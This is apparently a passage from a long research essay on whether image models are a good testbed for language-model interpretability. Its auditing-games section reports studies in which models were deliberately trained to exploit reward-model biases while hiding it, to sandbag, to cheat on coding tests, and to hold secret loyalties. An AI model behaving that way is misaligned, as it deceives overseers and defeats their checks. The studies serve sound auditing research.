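Suppose that, across the whole collection, a unit is strongly active over 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 12,000 pixels as "car", and 2,000 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is the 2,000 shared pixels divided by the 20,000 pixels in either set, or 0.10. Under the usual settings, given in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), "strongly active" means the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, and a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This unit would therefore count as a car detector, although four-fifths of its strongly active area contains no car.

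*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low, and notes that even the best published examples score only about 0.30 and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. The scores may be low partly because of how they are calculated. A unit's active region covers roughly 0.5% of the image area, so if cars cover 5% of the image area, a unit that detected only cars, without error, could score no higher than 0.10. A low score can therefore come from a good detector of something common as well as from a bad detector of something rare.

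Rotating the network's internal axes, which mixes the units together, made the match with human concepts worse, so the individual units were more meaningful than arbitrary directions. The method tests every network on the same images, so its scores can be compared across networks.

But Broden's labels show where the cars are in a picture, not what the network does with them. A unit's activations could overlap with cars without influencing whether the network answers "car", and Network Dissection doesn't test for that influence. It also gives a low score to a unit that responds to a clear concept missing from Broden. As Colin and colleagues observe, the method equates matching a list of human concepts with being understandable. Text can also have labels like Broden's, since linguists have long annotated words with their grammatical roles.

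### Models with known correct outputs

The commenter who replied to Joseph's post in 2024 was thinking of networks whose correct outputs are known. The commenter mentioned image autoencoders and networks that store a three-dimensional scene, which take a position and a viewing direction and return the colour and density there. A researcher can build a car in 3D modelling software, train such a network on rendered pictures of it, and look up the correct output for any point on the car.

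Suppose a point on the car door should have a red value of 0.80, and the network gives 0.79. The researcher switches off one unit and the output falls to 0.60. The error has grown from 0.01 to 0.20, so the unit was supplying red that belonged at that point. Now suppose a language model gives "car" a probability of 40% after the words "she parked the", and switching off a unit lowers this to 35%. The researcher can measure whether the model's predictions get better or worse on average over a large amount of text, but can't tell whether this one did, because nobody knows the ideal probability.

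The advantage is limited. The autoencoder in the original Stable Diffusion image generator compresses a picture to one forty-eighth as many numbers, so it can't reproduce every picture exactly. It has to lose some details, and nobody knows which ones it should ideally lose. Language researchers can also generate text for which the ideal predictions are known. If a program writes sentences by drawing each word with fixed probabilities, those probabilities are the ideal predictions.

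The commenter replied that such examples give up realism, whereas impressive image models have known outputs without any special effort. This is a fair point about convenience, but the commenter offered it as a hunch and reported no experiment. Also, knowing a model's output is not enough to know the mechanism that produced it.

### Compiled programs

Language researchers now also have networks whose mechanism is known. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compiled short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, so everything it computes is known. They credit earlier tests on image classifiers, which tied labels to backgrounds or reassigned labels, but note that those methods fixed only part of what the network computed.

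One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, it works like this:

1. Mark each x with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr converts the marking step into a layer of neurons and the averaging step into an attention head. It also gives each variable its own direction in the model's internal state. If an interpretability tool locates the marks in the wrong layer, the researcher knows the tool has failed.

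However, compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the internal state. The program for counting x's normally uses 14 dimensions but worked as well with 6. When they compressed a program that sorts numbers, its output was nearly always correct, but the contents of its layers no longer matched the original's. It had apparently switched to a different way of storing each number's destination, so the researchers no longer knew exactly how this more realistic network worked. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

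For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers in the usual way but forced each one to follow a known circuit. During training, they ran the network and the program it was meant to implement on two inputs, and in each they swapped one internal value between the two runs. They penalized the network if its output then differed from the program's. They also penalized it if swapping a part outside the intended circuit changed the output, which discouraged it from computing the answer elsewhere. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

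These networks can show which of two tools works better. ACDC finds circuits by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that matter. Earlier evidence didn't show clearly whether it was better than a rival method called Subnetwork Probing. On 16 of the InterpBench models, ACDC clearly beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that removes whole components, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. But each model performs only one task and has too few features to need superposition, so Gupta and colleagues could not use the models to test how well sparse autoencoders undo superposition.

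### Auditing games

Alignment researchers most want to detect hidden motives, and counting letters involves nothing like one. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a flaw into a language model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the main auditing game of 2025. It relied on *reward models*, networks that score an assistant's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model may have biases, and an assistant can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the designers wrote fictional documents about 52 such biases and trained a model on them. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that include chocolate in recipes, recommend films or use unnecessary decimal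 places. The designers then trained the assistant to act on these supposed biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three discovered its objective.

Human players can't replay a game once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, replaced them with an AI investigator, which solved the same game in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the investigator.

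For their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have the same kind of objective. After concealment training, questioning the model almost never revealed the objective. One sparse autoencoder feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped someone who didn't know what to look for.

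*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) ran a larger test. It planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. It used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model to conceal it, making 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, and could make ten guesses in each one.

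An investigator that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful added tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and pushing the model's activations toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the model began reporting faults it didn't have.

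Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the chat-only investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, and a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But two tools that didn't need internal access each raised it to 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for programming contests, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the investigator didn't make the connection. A test that scored only the features would have counted this as a success.

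*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a very different result from such a test. It planted objectives such as promoting an imaginary dessert brand, and the matching feature ranked first in all six runs. It ranked features by comparing conversations that brought out the objective with ones that didn't. An auditor could make that comparison only after working out which conversations to use.

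### Known answers without planting anything

Planted rules and objectives may be unrealistically easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) obtained known answers about behaviour that nobody planted. Its system looks through a model's ordinary responses for something unexpected, edits the prompt, and reruns the model many times.

In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could return. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The effect of the names was measured, although nobody knows everything that happened inside the model. A useful explanation of the mistake should help someone predict it.

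Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The predictor could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two other tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions, although all had helped in games with planted behaviours. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

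This result should lower confidence in every test that relies on planting something for a tool to find, including the image trojans. It also makes image models much less distinctive as test subjects. Language researchers can now test tools on networks whose whole mechanism they know, models with a concealed objective, and natural behaviour whose causes they can check by changing a few words of the input. Similar edits to photographs are possible but much more awkward.

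Image models keep some advantages. Because pixels can change gradually, a synthesis tool can construct a trigger that isn't in anyone's data, and the trojan benchmark tests this ability. The best AuditBench tools had to rely on another AI system to produce suitable text. The trojan benchmark also measures how much a tool helps people, whereas most of the recent language tests measure how much it helps an AI investigator. Which measure is more useful depends on whether people or AI will carry out future audits. However, the trojan benchmark compared its synthesis tools only with guessing, while AuditBench compared every tool with simply talking to the model, a much harder standard that several tools failed to meet.

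### The cost of computing

Image models are usually smaller than language models. GoogLeNet has about 7 million parameters, ResNet-50 about 26 million, and ViT-B, the standard medium-sized vision transformer, about 86 million. Among small open language models, GPT-2 small has 124 million, Pythia-410m has 410 million and Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.2 billion. The Llama model in the auditing games has 70 billion, roughly 800 times as many as ViT-B.

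Image models are also smaller relative to their abilities, as the 2024 commenter argued. Stable Diffusion can produce convincing pictures with about a billion parameters, while a language model of that size is much less impressive.

How much this saves in practice depends on the experiment. Training a sparse autoencoder is a good example, because Colin and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the work. They used the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Most of their models divide an image into 196 patches, and each patch provides one activation vector:

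1,280,000 × 196 ≈ 251 million vectors

Each vector from a ViT-B has 768 numbers, and their dictionary has ten times as many entries, or 7,680. The autoencoder's encoding and decoding grids together have:

2 × 7,680 × 768 ≈ 11.8 million weights

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) lists published autoencoders for Pythia-410m and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 65,000 and 131,000 entries respectively. The same calculation gives the following sizes.

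| | ViT-B | Pythia-410m | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per activation vector | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Dictionary entries | 7,680 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Entries per number | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| Autoencoder weights | 11.8 million | 134 million | 537 million |

The autoencoder for Pythia is about 11 times as large as the one for ViT-B, and the one for Llama is about 46 times as large. But most of this difference comes from the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With ten dictionary entries per activation dimension, the Pythia autoencoder would have 21 million weights, less than twice as many as the ViT-B one.

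On a modern graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, one pass over 251 million vectors would take about ten minutes for the image experiment. The Llama experiment, with the published dictionary size and the same number of vectors, would take about four hours. These rough estimates assume that, for each patch or token, running a transformer takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and training an autoencoder takes about six per weight. The image experiment would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in total.

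A twentyfold saving matters little for a single experiment, which costs less than a dollar instead of perhaps ten or twenty. It matters more if a student wants to try a hundred variations, if the alternative is a very large model, or if each new model needs its own autoencoder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues made language models underperform on purpose, and their auditors didn't try sparse autoencoders because training one for every model would have taken too much time and effort.

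### The cost of people and missing tools

Someone still has to find out what the features mean, which can cost far more than the computing. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 participants $2.95 each, roughly $1,300 in total, for some 15,000 responses, or about nine cents per response. At that rate, collecting three descriptions for each of the 7,680 features in one dictionary would cost about $2,000, thousands of times as much as the ten minutes of computing.

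Automation could change this, but it has to be accurate. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with CLIP and found that people were better at identifying the triggers. The language experiments by Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem because rerunning a model on an edited prompt gives the answer, so nobody has to judge a description. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars with a leading AI model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

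Researchers who choose image models may also have to build their own tools. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) aims to trace the connections between parts of a vision transformer, as ACDC does for language models. Such methods compare a normal input with one that lacks the relevant information. Removing a car from a photograph takes one program to find its outline and another to fill the gap with plausible background. If the filling looks strange, the network may respond to that instead of to the car's absence.

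Żukowska and colleagues solved this by using ImageNet pictures that others had already processed in this way. They also had to simplify the network's map of connections to make the search manageable. Their circuits for recognising particular categories were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods, but the work came three years after ACDC. A researcher studying Pythia or Llama can download the model and a trained autoencoder and start experimenting the same day.

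## Have lessons from image models carried over to language models?

Image models are a cheap testbed, but they are of little use for alignment if their lessons apply only to image models. The best evidence that the lessons carry over is that language researchers now use several of the field's central ideas that first appeared in papers on image models. That order alone proves little, because language researchers may have reached the same ideas on their own, and only ideas they borrowed count in favor of more work on images.

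### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks: features are the basic units and correspond to directions among neurons; weights join features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks, which they called *universality*. They described all three as speculative and compared them with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

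Language researchers openly adopted the first two claims. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) credits *Zoom In* with introducing the concept of a circuit, then lists the language papers that followed. Olah also brought the ideas to language models himself when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where in 2021 he and others published a framework for finding circuits in transformers.

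The meaning of "circuit" changed when researchers moved from image models to language models. In InceptionV1, researchers named the features and then read the weights between them. As Żukowska and colleagues explain, language researchers settled on larger units, attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them, and they look for the smallest set of connections that preserves a behavior. Attention is probably one reason. The weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron in InceptionV1 is the same for every photograph, but an attention head computes how much one token takes from another for each input, so researchers have no single number to read. Convolutional classifiers like InceptionV1 have no attention, so work on them gave researchers no practice with a component found in every transformer.

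Language researchers would probably have found meaningful units without the image research. By 2015, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei had already described single units in a text-generating network that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. The image research had more influence on the practice of tracing weights from one unit to the next and treating the result as an algorithm.

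The evidence for universality is patchier. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four convolutional networks, along with *high-low frequency detectors*, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other and seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Vision transformers later provided a stronger test because their design is so different from that of convolutional networks. The 2025 study of vision transformers found curve detectors in an early layer, each tuned to a different angle, that together cover the full circle. It also traced how one of them forms, with color contrasts combining into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and simple curves into a more complex curve, much as in InceptionV1.

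Wes Gurnee and others reported in 2024 that only 1% to 5% of neurons in GPT-2 language models reappeared when training started from different random values. Superposition may explain the low figure, since the same features could be spread over different neurons each time. The testbed argument depends on image models being similar to language models. Neither this study nor the one by Olah and colleagues, which compared only image classifiers, tested that. Olah and colleagues did allow for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others from scratch, and the rest of the evidence mostly fits that case.

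### Neurons with unrelated meanings

Researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons in image models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and others found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Papers from 2016 and 2020 described vision neurons that fire on unrelated concepts. In 2020 Geva and others found that the neurons they examined in a small language model each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

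Such neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't examine any of them separately.

InceptionV1 also provided a clue about why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One layer has a clean car detector, but the next has none and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it didn't mix them because it was unable to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

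In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the suggestion into a theory and tested it on tiny artificial networks. Olah is an author of both papers, and the second opens with an imaginary ideal image classifier in which every neuron has one clear meaning. In response, several groups built sparse autoencoders for language models. This is the clearest case of transfer in the record, because an observation about images led to a theory about networks in general, which led to a tool for language models.

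Even so, language researchers could have discovered superposition without the image work. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and others showed that the list of numbers representing a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of one list per sense, and that a sparse method can recover the parts. They used the phrase "linear superposition". Olah finds much more superposition in language transformers than in vision models, so anyone who tried to interpret a language model's neurons would soon have encountered it. The image work probably led to the theory a year or two sooner, though nobody can measure that.

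### Curves and character counts

Researchers at Anthropic found something in a language model that resembles the curve detectors. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. Suppose each line holds 50 characters and the current one already has 42. If the next word has nine letters, it won't fit, so the model should predict a line break. But the model receives tokens, which don't include their character counts. It has to learn the lengths, add them up, subtract the total from the line width and compare the remainder with the length of the next word.

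Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range that overlaps with others, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. If those two features are about equally active, the count is around 50. Curve detectors divide up angles in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues call the counting features "quite analogous" to curve detectors and to brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

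They then averaged the model's internal state for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The researchers explain the shape as a compromise. A straight line would take up only one dimension but make neighboring counts hard to distinguish, while a separate direction for every count would take up 150. The curve keeps the counts distinct using about six. A similar curve represents the line width. To compare the count with the width, some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset, and the match is strongest when the line is nearly full.

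Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the internal state that encodes the count with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@", which marks a new starting point in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. This diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break.

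Sparse features, not the resemblance to curve detectors, led them to the discovery. They had first trained simple probes for quantities they expected to find, but this failed because they didn't know which quantities the model used. Their paper cites earlier work on language models that had found numbers arranged in a helix and structured representations of the months of the year. One of the units that Karpathy and his co-authors described in 2015 had counted the length of a line. Language researchers would very likely have found the counting curve without InceptionV1. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has since reported features with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

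A way of working may have carried over. When Gurnee and colleagues first looked at passages that activated their features, they saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and couldn't tell them apart. The differences became clear only after they made artificial text with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, and plotted each feature's activity against the character count. Cammarata and colleagues had done much the same with drawn curves. The method also has an older source, since *Zoom In* describes it as a classic technique of visual neuroscience and thanks Brian Wandell for pressing the team in 2019 on response curves and the importance of families of neurons.

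A study of an image model reached a related conclusion about geometry in the same month. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2. If features were simply independent directions, the entries should have spread out as evenly as possible. They clustered instead, and some formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Fel and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average

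w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , with every w at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

so its output always lies somewhere between the vectors v that it averages. The model then adds the outputs of its heads. The result for one patch could therefore place it near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colors and near "fluffy" among textures, all at once. Concepts would be regions around typical examples, with no single arrow for each.

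Language models use the same kind of attention, so the idea could apply to them, but Fel and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and have tested it only on DINOv2. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists curved structures from text, image and genomic models, so research on image models was one of several ways to learn about them.

### Registers and attention sinks

In September 2023, Timothée Darcet and others, mostly at Meta, reported that DINOv2 and other vision transformers produced unusually large activations in a few image patches. These patches were usually in plain areas of background, and they held information about the whole image instead of their own small part of it. The models seemed to be using them as scratch space. When the researchers added a few blank tokens, called *registers*, the large activations moved to the registers and no longer appeared in the patches.

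In the same week, Guangxuan Xiao and others described *attention sinks* in language models, so neither report could have led to the other. Many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to collect still has to put them somewhere. Kevin Clark and others had already reported in 2019 that heads in the language model BERT often focus on a separator token, and suggested that this was how they did nothing. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and others found *massive activations*, a handful of values thousands of times larger than the rest, in language models and connected them with attention sinks. They also examined vision transformers and compared the massive activations with registers.

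In this case, the image work did not come first, and language researchers didn't need it. The case instead supports the claim that transformers develop similar behaviors whatever kind of data they process, which would make a vision transformer a better testbed than InceptionV1.

The details still differ, and someone who knew only about registers would not have predicted how one language model uses attention sinks. Fel and colleagues studied a version of DINOv2 with four registers and found hundreds of features that are active only in the registers. These features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or distortion from a wide-angle lens. Only one feature was exclusive to the class token, which the designers had intended for information about the whole image. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found heads that use the last line break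 as a sink for a certain number of tokens, then stop attending to it. Different heads stop at different distances, which helps the model work out how far along the line it is.

### What stayed behind

Some of the most successful methods for studying image models have no equally successful version for language models. Feature visualization works by adjusting the input in small steps, which isn't possible with text. Researchers also used rotational symmetry to make the curve circuit manageable, but sentences have no rotated copies. Some language methods are equally hard to apply to images, since the one-word edits that language researchers rely on have no clean counterpart in photographs.

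### Language methods on image models

Since 2024, lessons have mostly carried over from language models to image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network where the circuits work began. Some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The autoencoder also revealed curve detectors that were absent from the well-known family of neurons. Months of careful study had missed them because researchers had looked at one neuron at a time. This is a warning for Olah's hope of a complete inventory of features, because the gaps were in the best-understood part of any vision model.

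Sparse autoencoders have older roots in the study of vision. The same paper traces them to dictionary learning, citing 1997 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who were trying to explain how the brain's visual cortex encodes natural images. Researchers later applied the method to language, and then to images again.

The 2025 study of vision transformers examined every layer of three models: an ordinary classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers labeled about 6,600 features by hand, and 16 people from outside the field compared features with raw neurons without knowing which was which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. They became more complex with depth, from colors and lines to parts of animals and whole objects. Some reflected how a vision transformer divides its input into patches. A detector for L-shaped corners, for example, failed when the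 corner crossed a patch boundary.

The team then linked features across layers into circuits. The circuit for a Granny Smith apple begins with green, adds roundness halfway through and ends with a feature specific to that kind of apple. The circuit for "freight car" included graffiti, because many freight cars in the training photographs are covered in it. When the researchers switched off such misleading features in seven categories, the model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue, and its overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

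Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC, a method for finding circuits in language models, to image models. In an ordinary vision transformer, they found that fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to recognize a category almost as well as the whole network does. They also found the circuit behind a known weakness of CLIP, which can misclassify a picture if someone writes a misleading word on it. Suppressing that circuit cut the success rate of attacks that used large lettering from 39.1% to 2.8%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 57.0% to 55.8%.

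In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) borrowed a newer tool, the *transcoder*, to study how CLIP and DINO recognize abstract ideas such as "angry" in nearly 270,000 icons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, while a transcoder approximates what a block of neurons does to them, so its features can stand in for the computation. The models detected colors and simple shapes first, then concrete things such as fire or a face, and finally the abstract idea. When an icon contained written words, the models used a different process based on the text.

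### Do the tools have the same faults in both domains?

If a tool's strengths and weaknesses match across images and text, researchers can test it on whichever takes fewer resources. They often match in broad outline. Sparse features are easier to interpret than neurons in both. People find features in the middle layers of vision transformers hardest to understand, and the 2025 study notes similar reports from language models. Żukowska and colleagues found that pairs of circuits for the same category, identified using different photographs, shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They compare this with evidence that language models also have several partly overlapping routes to the same answer.

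Two circuit-finding methods ranked in opposite order on language models and vision transformers. One of them, ACDC, is slow because it tests connections one at a time, so language researchers developed a shortcut that estimates the importance of every connection from gradients. Aaquib Syed and others reported in 2024 that the shortcut outperformed the slow method on language models. But Żukowska and colleagues found that on the ordinary vision transformer, the basic shortcut did little better than removing connections at random, and an improved version needed about ten times as many connections as the slow method for the same accuracy. Gradients in vision transformers are known to be noisy, and the 2025 study had to correct them. On its ordinary classifier, the correction raised a score for how well the circuits reproduce the model's output from 74.2% to 94.1%. Żukowska and colleagues were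 testing their own method, and the experiments differ in other ways too. Still, results on image models would have led a researcher to choose a different method for language models, and possibly the wrong one.

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison, because one team ran the same test on image and language models. In both, retraining an autoencoder from a different random start produces a partly different dictionary of features, as Colin and colleagues saw with CLIP. This makes it hard to know which features belong to the model and which arose by chance in training the autoencoder.

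*Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Fel and others, proposed a solution for vision models. The researchers first group the model's activations into clusters and take the center of each. Every dictionary entry must then be a weighted average of these centers:

D = WC

where C contains the centers, and each row of W contains weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The entries can't wander far from real data, and two dictionaries trained this way agreed much more closely than ordinary ones did.

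Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler reason for the agreement. Each entry starts out equal to one of the centers, and every run uses the same centers. The two dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, so their similarity at the end doesn't show that training led them to the same place. To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same starting values without the restriction. They measured the difference between two runs by pairing each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other and averaging

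1 − cos(angle between the two entries)

over the best possible pairing. Identical dictionaries score 0, and entries at right angles score 1. The reconstruction scores in the table are better when they are closer to 1.

| Autoencoder | Difference between runs, DINOv2 | Difference between runs, Pythia-160m | Reconstruction, DINOv2 | Reconstruction, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
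| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

In both the image model and the language model, sharing a starting point makes the runs agree, and the archetypal restriction makes them agree less. In a longer experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different starting points, and their dictionaries moved closer together about half as fast as ordinary ones.

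However, the restriction lowers the reconstruction score by only 0.03 for DINOv2, compared with 0.18 for Pythia. Anyone who had tried the method only on images would have concluded that the restriction barely affects reconstruction. The tests were small, using photographs of rabbits for the image model and a single layer of one small language model, so the exact figures may not hold up. They suggest that tests on image models can reveal a flaw in a tool's logic but are a poor guide to how well the tool will perform on text.

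Curved features also cause trouble in both domains. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* explains that a single dictionary entry covers only part of a curved structure, so researchers have to study a group of entries together to recover its shape. A person who labels the counting features one by one may see ten vague features about line breaks. Automatic labels don't solve this. T-Tech found that they often miss what counting features do, and the 2025 study of vision transformers describes automatic labeling as much harder for images than for language.

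### Concepts without names

The commenter who defended image models in the 2024 discussion of Joseph's post also argued that language may mislead researchers because it seems transparent. They choose a familiar category, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it. They call a feature interpretable if they already have a word for it. But much of language models' ability probably comes from concepts that people have never named. The commenter called an imaginary example a "frobnoloid". When researchers find a feature for such a concept, they are tempted to conclude that the tool has failed or that the model is behaving strangely.

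The temptation is weaker with images because people have fewer words for what they see. Someone can notice that an image generator handles light on wet pavement beautifully, yet be unable to say exactly what it has learned. Painters and photographers have terms for some of these things, but probably only a small share. The argument is that researchers who learned to work with nameless concepts in image models would be better prepared to recognize them in language models.

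Joseph took this further in her reply. She regards language as a layer on top of perception, which human culture has already divided into convenient pieces, so interpretability is easier there than it will be elsewhere. Bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and future AI systems may likewise have senses that people lack and may divide the world in ways that no human language does. She mentioned DINO, which learns from images without any text, as freer of human categories than CLIP. She thought this could be an advantage or a safety problem, depending on the situation, and described her ideas as intuitions she had yet to formalize.

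DINOv2 is therefore a natural place to test the argument, and Fel and colleagues did find features there that don't correspond to ordinary objects. The strangest are those they call "Elsewhere" concepts. One is active across almost all of a photograph of a rabbit except the rabbit itself. Its activation disappears when the researchers mask the rabbit, so it isn't a background detector. It seems to mean something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". Such features were among the three most important for recognizing rabbits, foxes, cats and several other categories. Fel and colleagues see them as a kind of learned negation. A simpler reading is that attention copies information about the rabbit to patches that contain little else, much as vision transformers without registers use plain background patches as scratch space.

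Other discoveries were less exotic. The features that matter for estimating distance fell into three groups, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes between fine and smooth texture. Researchers who study human vision have long known about similar cues. High-low frequency detectors also surprised Olah and colleagues, who called them simple and elegant once they understood them. So image models do contain useful concepts that researchers didn't expect. But the published examples all have short descriptions now, partly because features that nobody can describe rarely appear in a paper. These examples show that a list of nouns is too limited to describe what image models represent, but they are far less alien than the world models Joseph had in mind.

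The tools can also hide concepts that have no name. Ding and colleagues labeled their features by having a language model list what is visible in each group of icons, then matching each feature to a word on the list. A feature with no word on the list gets the closest one. If a feature responds to both red and circles, their method labels it only "red" whenever the icon has no circle. This is reasonable for tracing how a model recognizes "angry", but it would never reveal a concept without a name.

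Unstable dictionaries make the problem worse. When a sparse autoencoder produces a feature that responds to wheels, researchers have some independent reason to believe in it, because wheels exist and matter for recognizing cars. A feature that matches no known concept lacks that support, and if it also vanishes when the autoencoder is retrained, researchers can't tell whether it was a new concept or an accident. Fel and colleagues recognized this danger and used the archetypal method for DINOv2 because they expected it to give reproducible features. Brzozowski and Chung have removed much of the reason to expect that. They haven't shown that any particular feature is spurious, and the masking experiments remain evidence for the "Elsewhere" concepts, but nobody yet knows how many of the 32,000 entries would reappear after retraining.

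The argument from unnamed concepts is also in tension with the claim that image features are easy to check. A person can check the label "wheel" at a glance because they know what a wheel looks like, but a glance at an "Elsewhere" concept is misleading. Its heatmap highlights grass and sky, so an observer would naturally conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by their surroundings. Fel and colleagues warn about this mistake, and people in the study by Colin and colleagues were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. Image features can be easy to verify or can extend a researcher's concepts, but the same feature seldom does both.

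Researchers who study language models encounter unfamiliar concepts anyway. One is "between 35 and 55 characters since the last line break", which no reader thinks of while reading. Gurnee and colleagues did not recognize it at first, but they worked it out on text, without any practice on DINOv2. Text also made the decisive experiment easy, because a short program could wrap the same prose at 28 different widths.

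## Is work on image models a detour from where alignment risk lies?

Researchers found out how Claude counts characters by experimenting on Claude. Critics of vision interpretability think alignment research should generally work this way, and that anyone worried about language-based agents should study language-based agents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment risk comes from AI systems that pursue aims over many steps, form beliefs about the people overseeing them, and act through tools such as a command line or a web browser.
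2. Image classifiers do none of these things.
3. Dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.
4. Alignment researchers should therefore put their effort into language-based agents.

Nobody disputes the second premise, since InceptionV1 only outputs scores. The third premise is a forecast. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, treats artificial general intelligence within two to five years as likely enough to make work that produces results in that time especially valuable. It adds that research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if artificial general intelligence is 20 years away.

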